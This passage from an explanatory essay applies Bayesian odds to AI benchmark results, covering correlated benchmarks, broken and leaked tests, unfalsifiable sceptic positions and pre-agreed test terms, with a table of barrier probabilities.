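Odds of 0.12 to 1 are a probability of about 11 per cent. Three independent passes multiply the starting odds by 0.2/0.7 three times, lowering the probability to about 1 per cent.

Three coding benchmarks that draw on the same public projects aren't independent, because a model that has seen the answers to one has probably seen the answers to the others. If the three passes amount to one piece of evidence, the probability stays at 11 per cent. People who list a dozen benchmark records as a dozen reasons to expect human-level AI are often counting the same evidence more than once.

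The same arithmetic shows how faulty tests affect results. In the table, a "broken" test has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting every answer, and with a "leaked" test there is a 50 per cent chance that the model already knows the answer and passes regardless of its ability.

| Kind of test | Chance of a barrier after a pass | Chance of a barrier after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 11% | 53% |
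| Broken | 11% | 35% |
| Leaked | 23% | 53% |

A failure on the broken test barely changes the starting figure of 30 per cent, but a pass is as informative as ever. The reverse is true of the leaked test. So before accepting a failure, it makes sense to check whether anyone could have passed, and before accepting a pass, whether the model had seen the answer.

For some claims, no test score is evidence either way. Searle's view that a program understands nothing is compatible with every level of performance, so any score is equally likely whether he is right or wrong. The ratio of those two chances is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

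A sceptic can put an ordinary claim in the same position by redefining the barrier. Suppose the model passes and the sceptic replies that the true barrier is something else, as they would have after any pass. Then a pass was just as likely with the barrier as without it, and the 30 per cent does not change. This protects the belief only by making the test worthless, so the sceptic can't count a failure as support either.

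People may still revise their views after a surprise, as long as they also lower their confidence that a barrier exists. If the 30 per cent was spread evenly over three possible barriers, and a result rules one out, 20 points are left for a barrier against 70 for none, so the chance that there is one falls to 22 per cent. A sceptic who still says 30 per cent after each barrier is ruled out hasn't taken the results into account.

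Proponents use their own version of this trick when they blame every failure on poor elicitation. They can avoid it by agreeing before the test on the number of attempts, the tools and the budget the model will get. The ten-task test that Marcus and Brundage agreed on is a good example of setting terms early, because anyone can notice if either of them later tries to move the pass mark.
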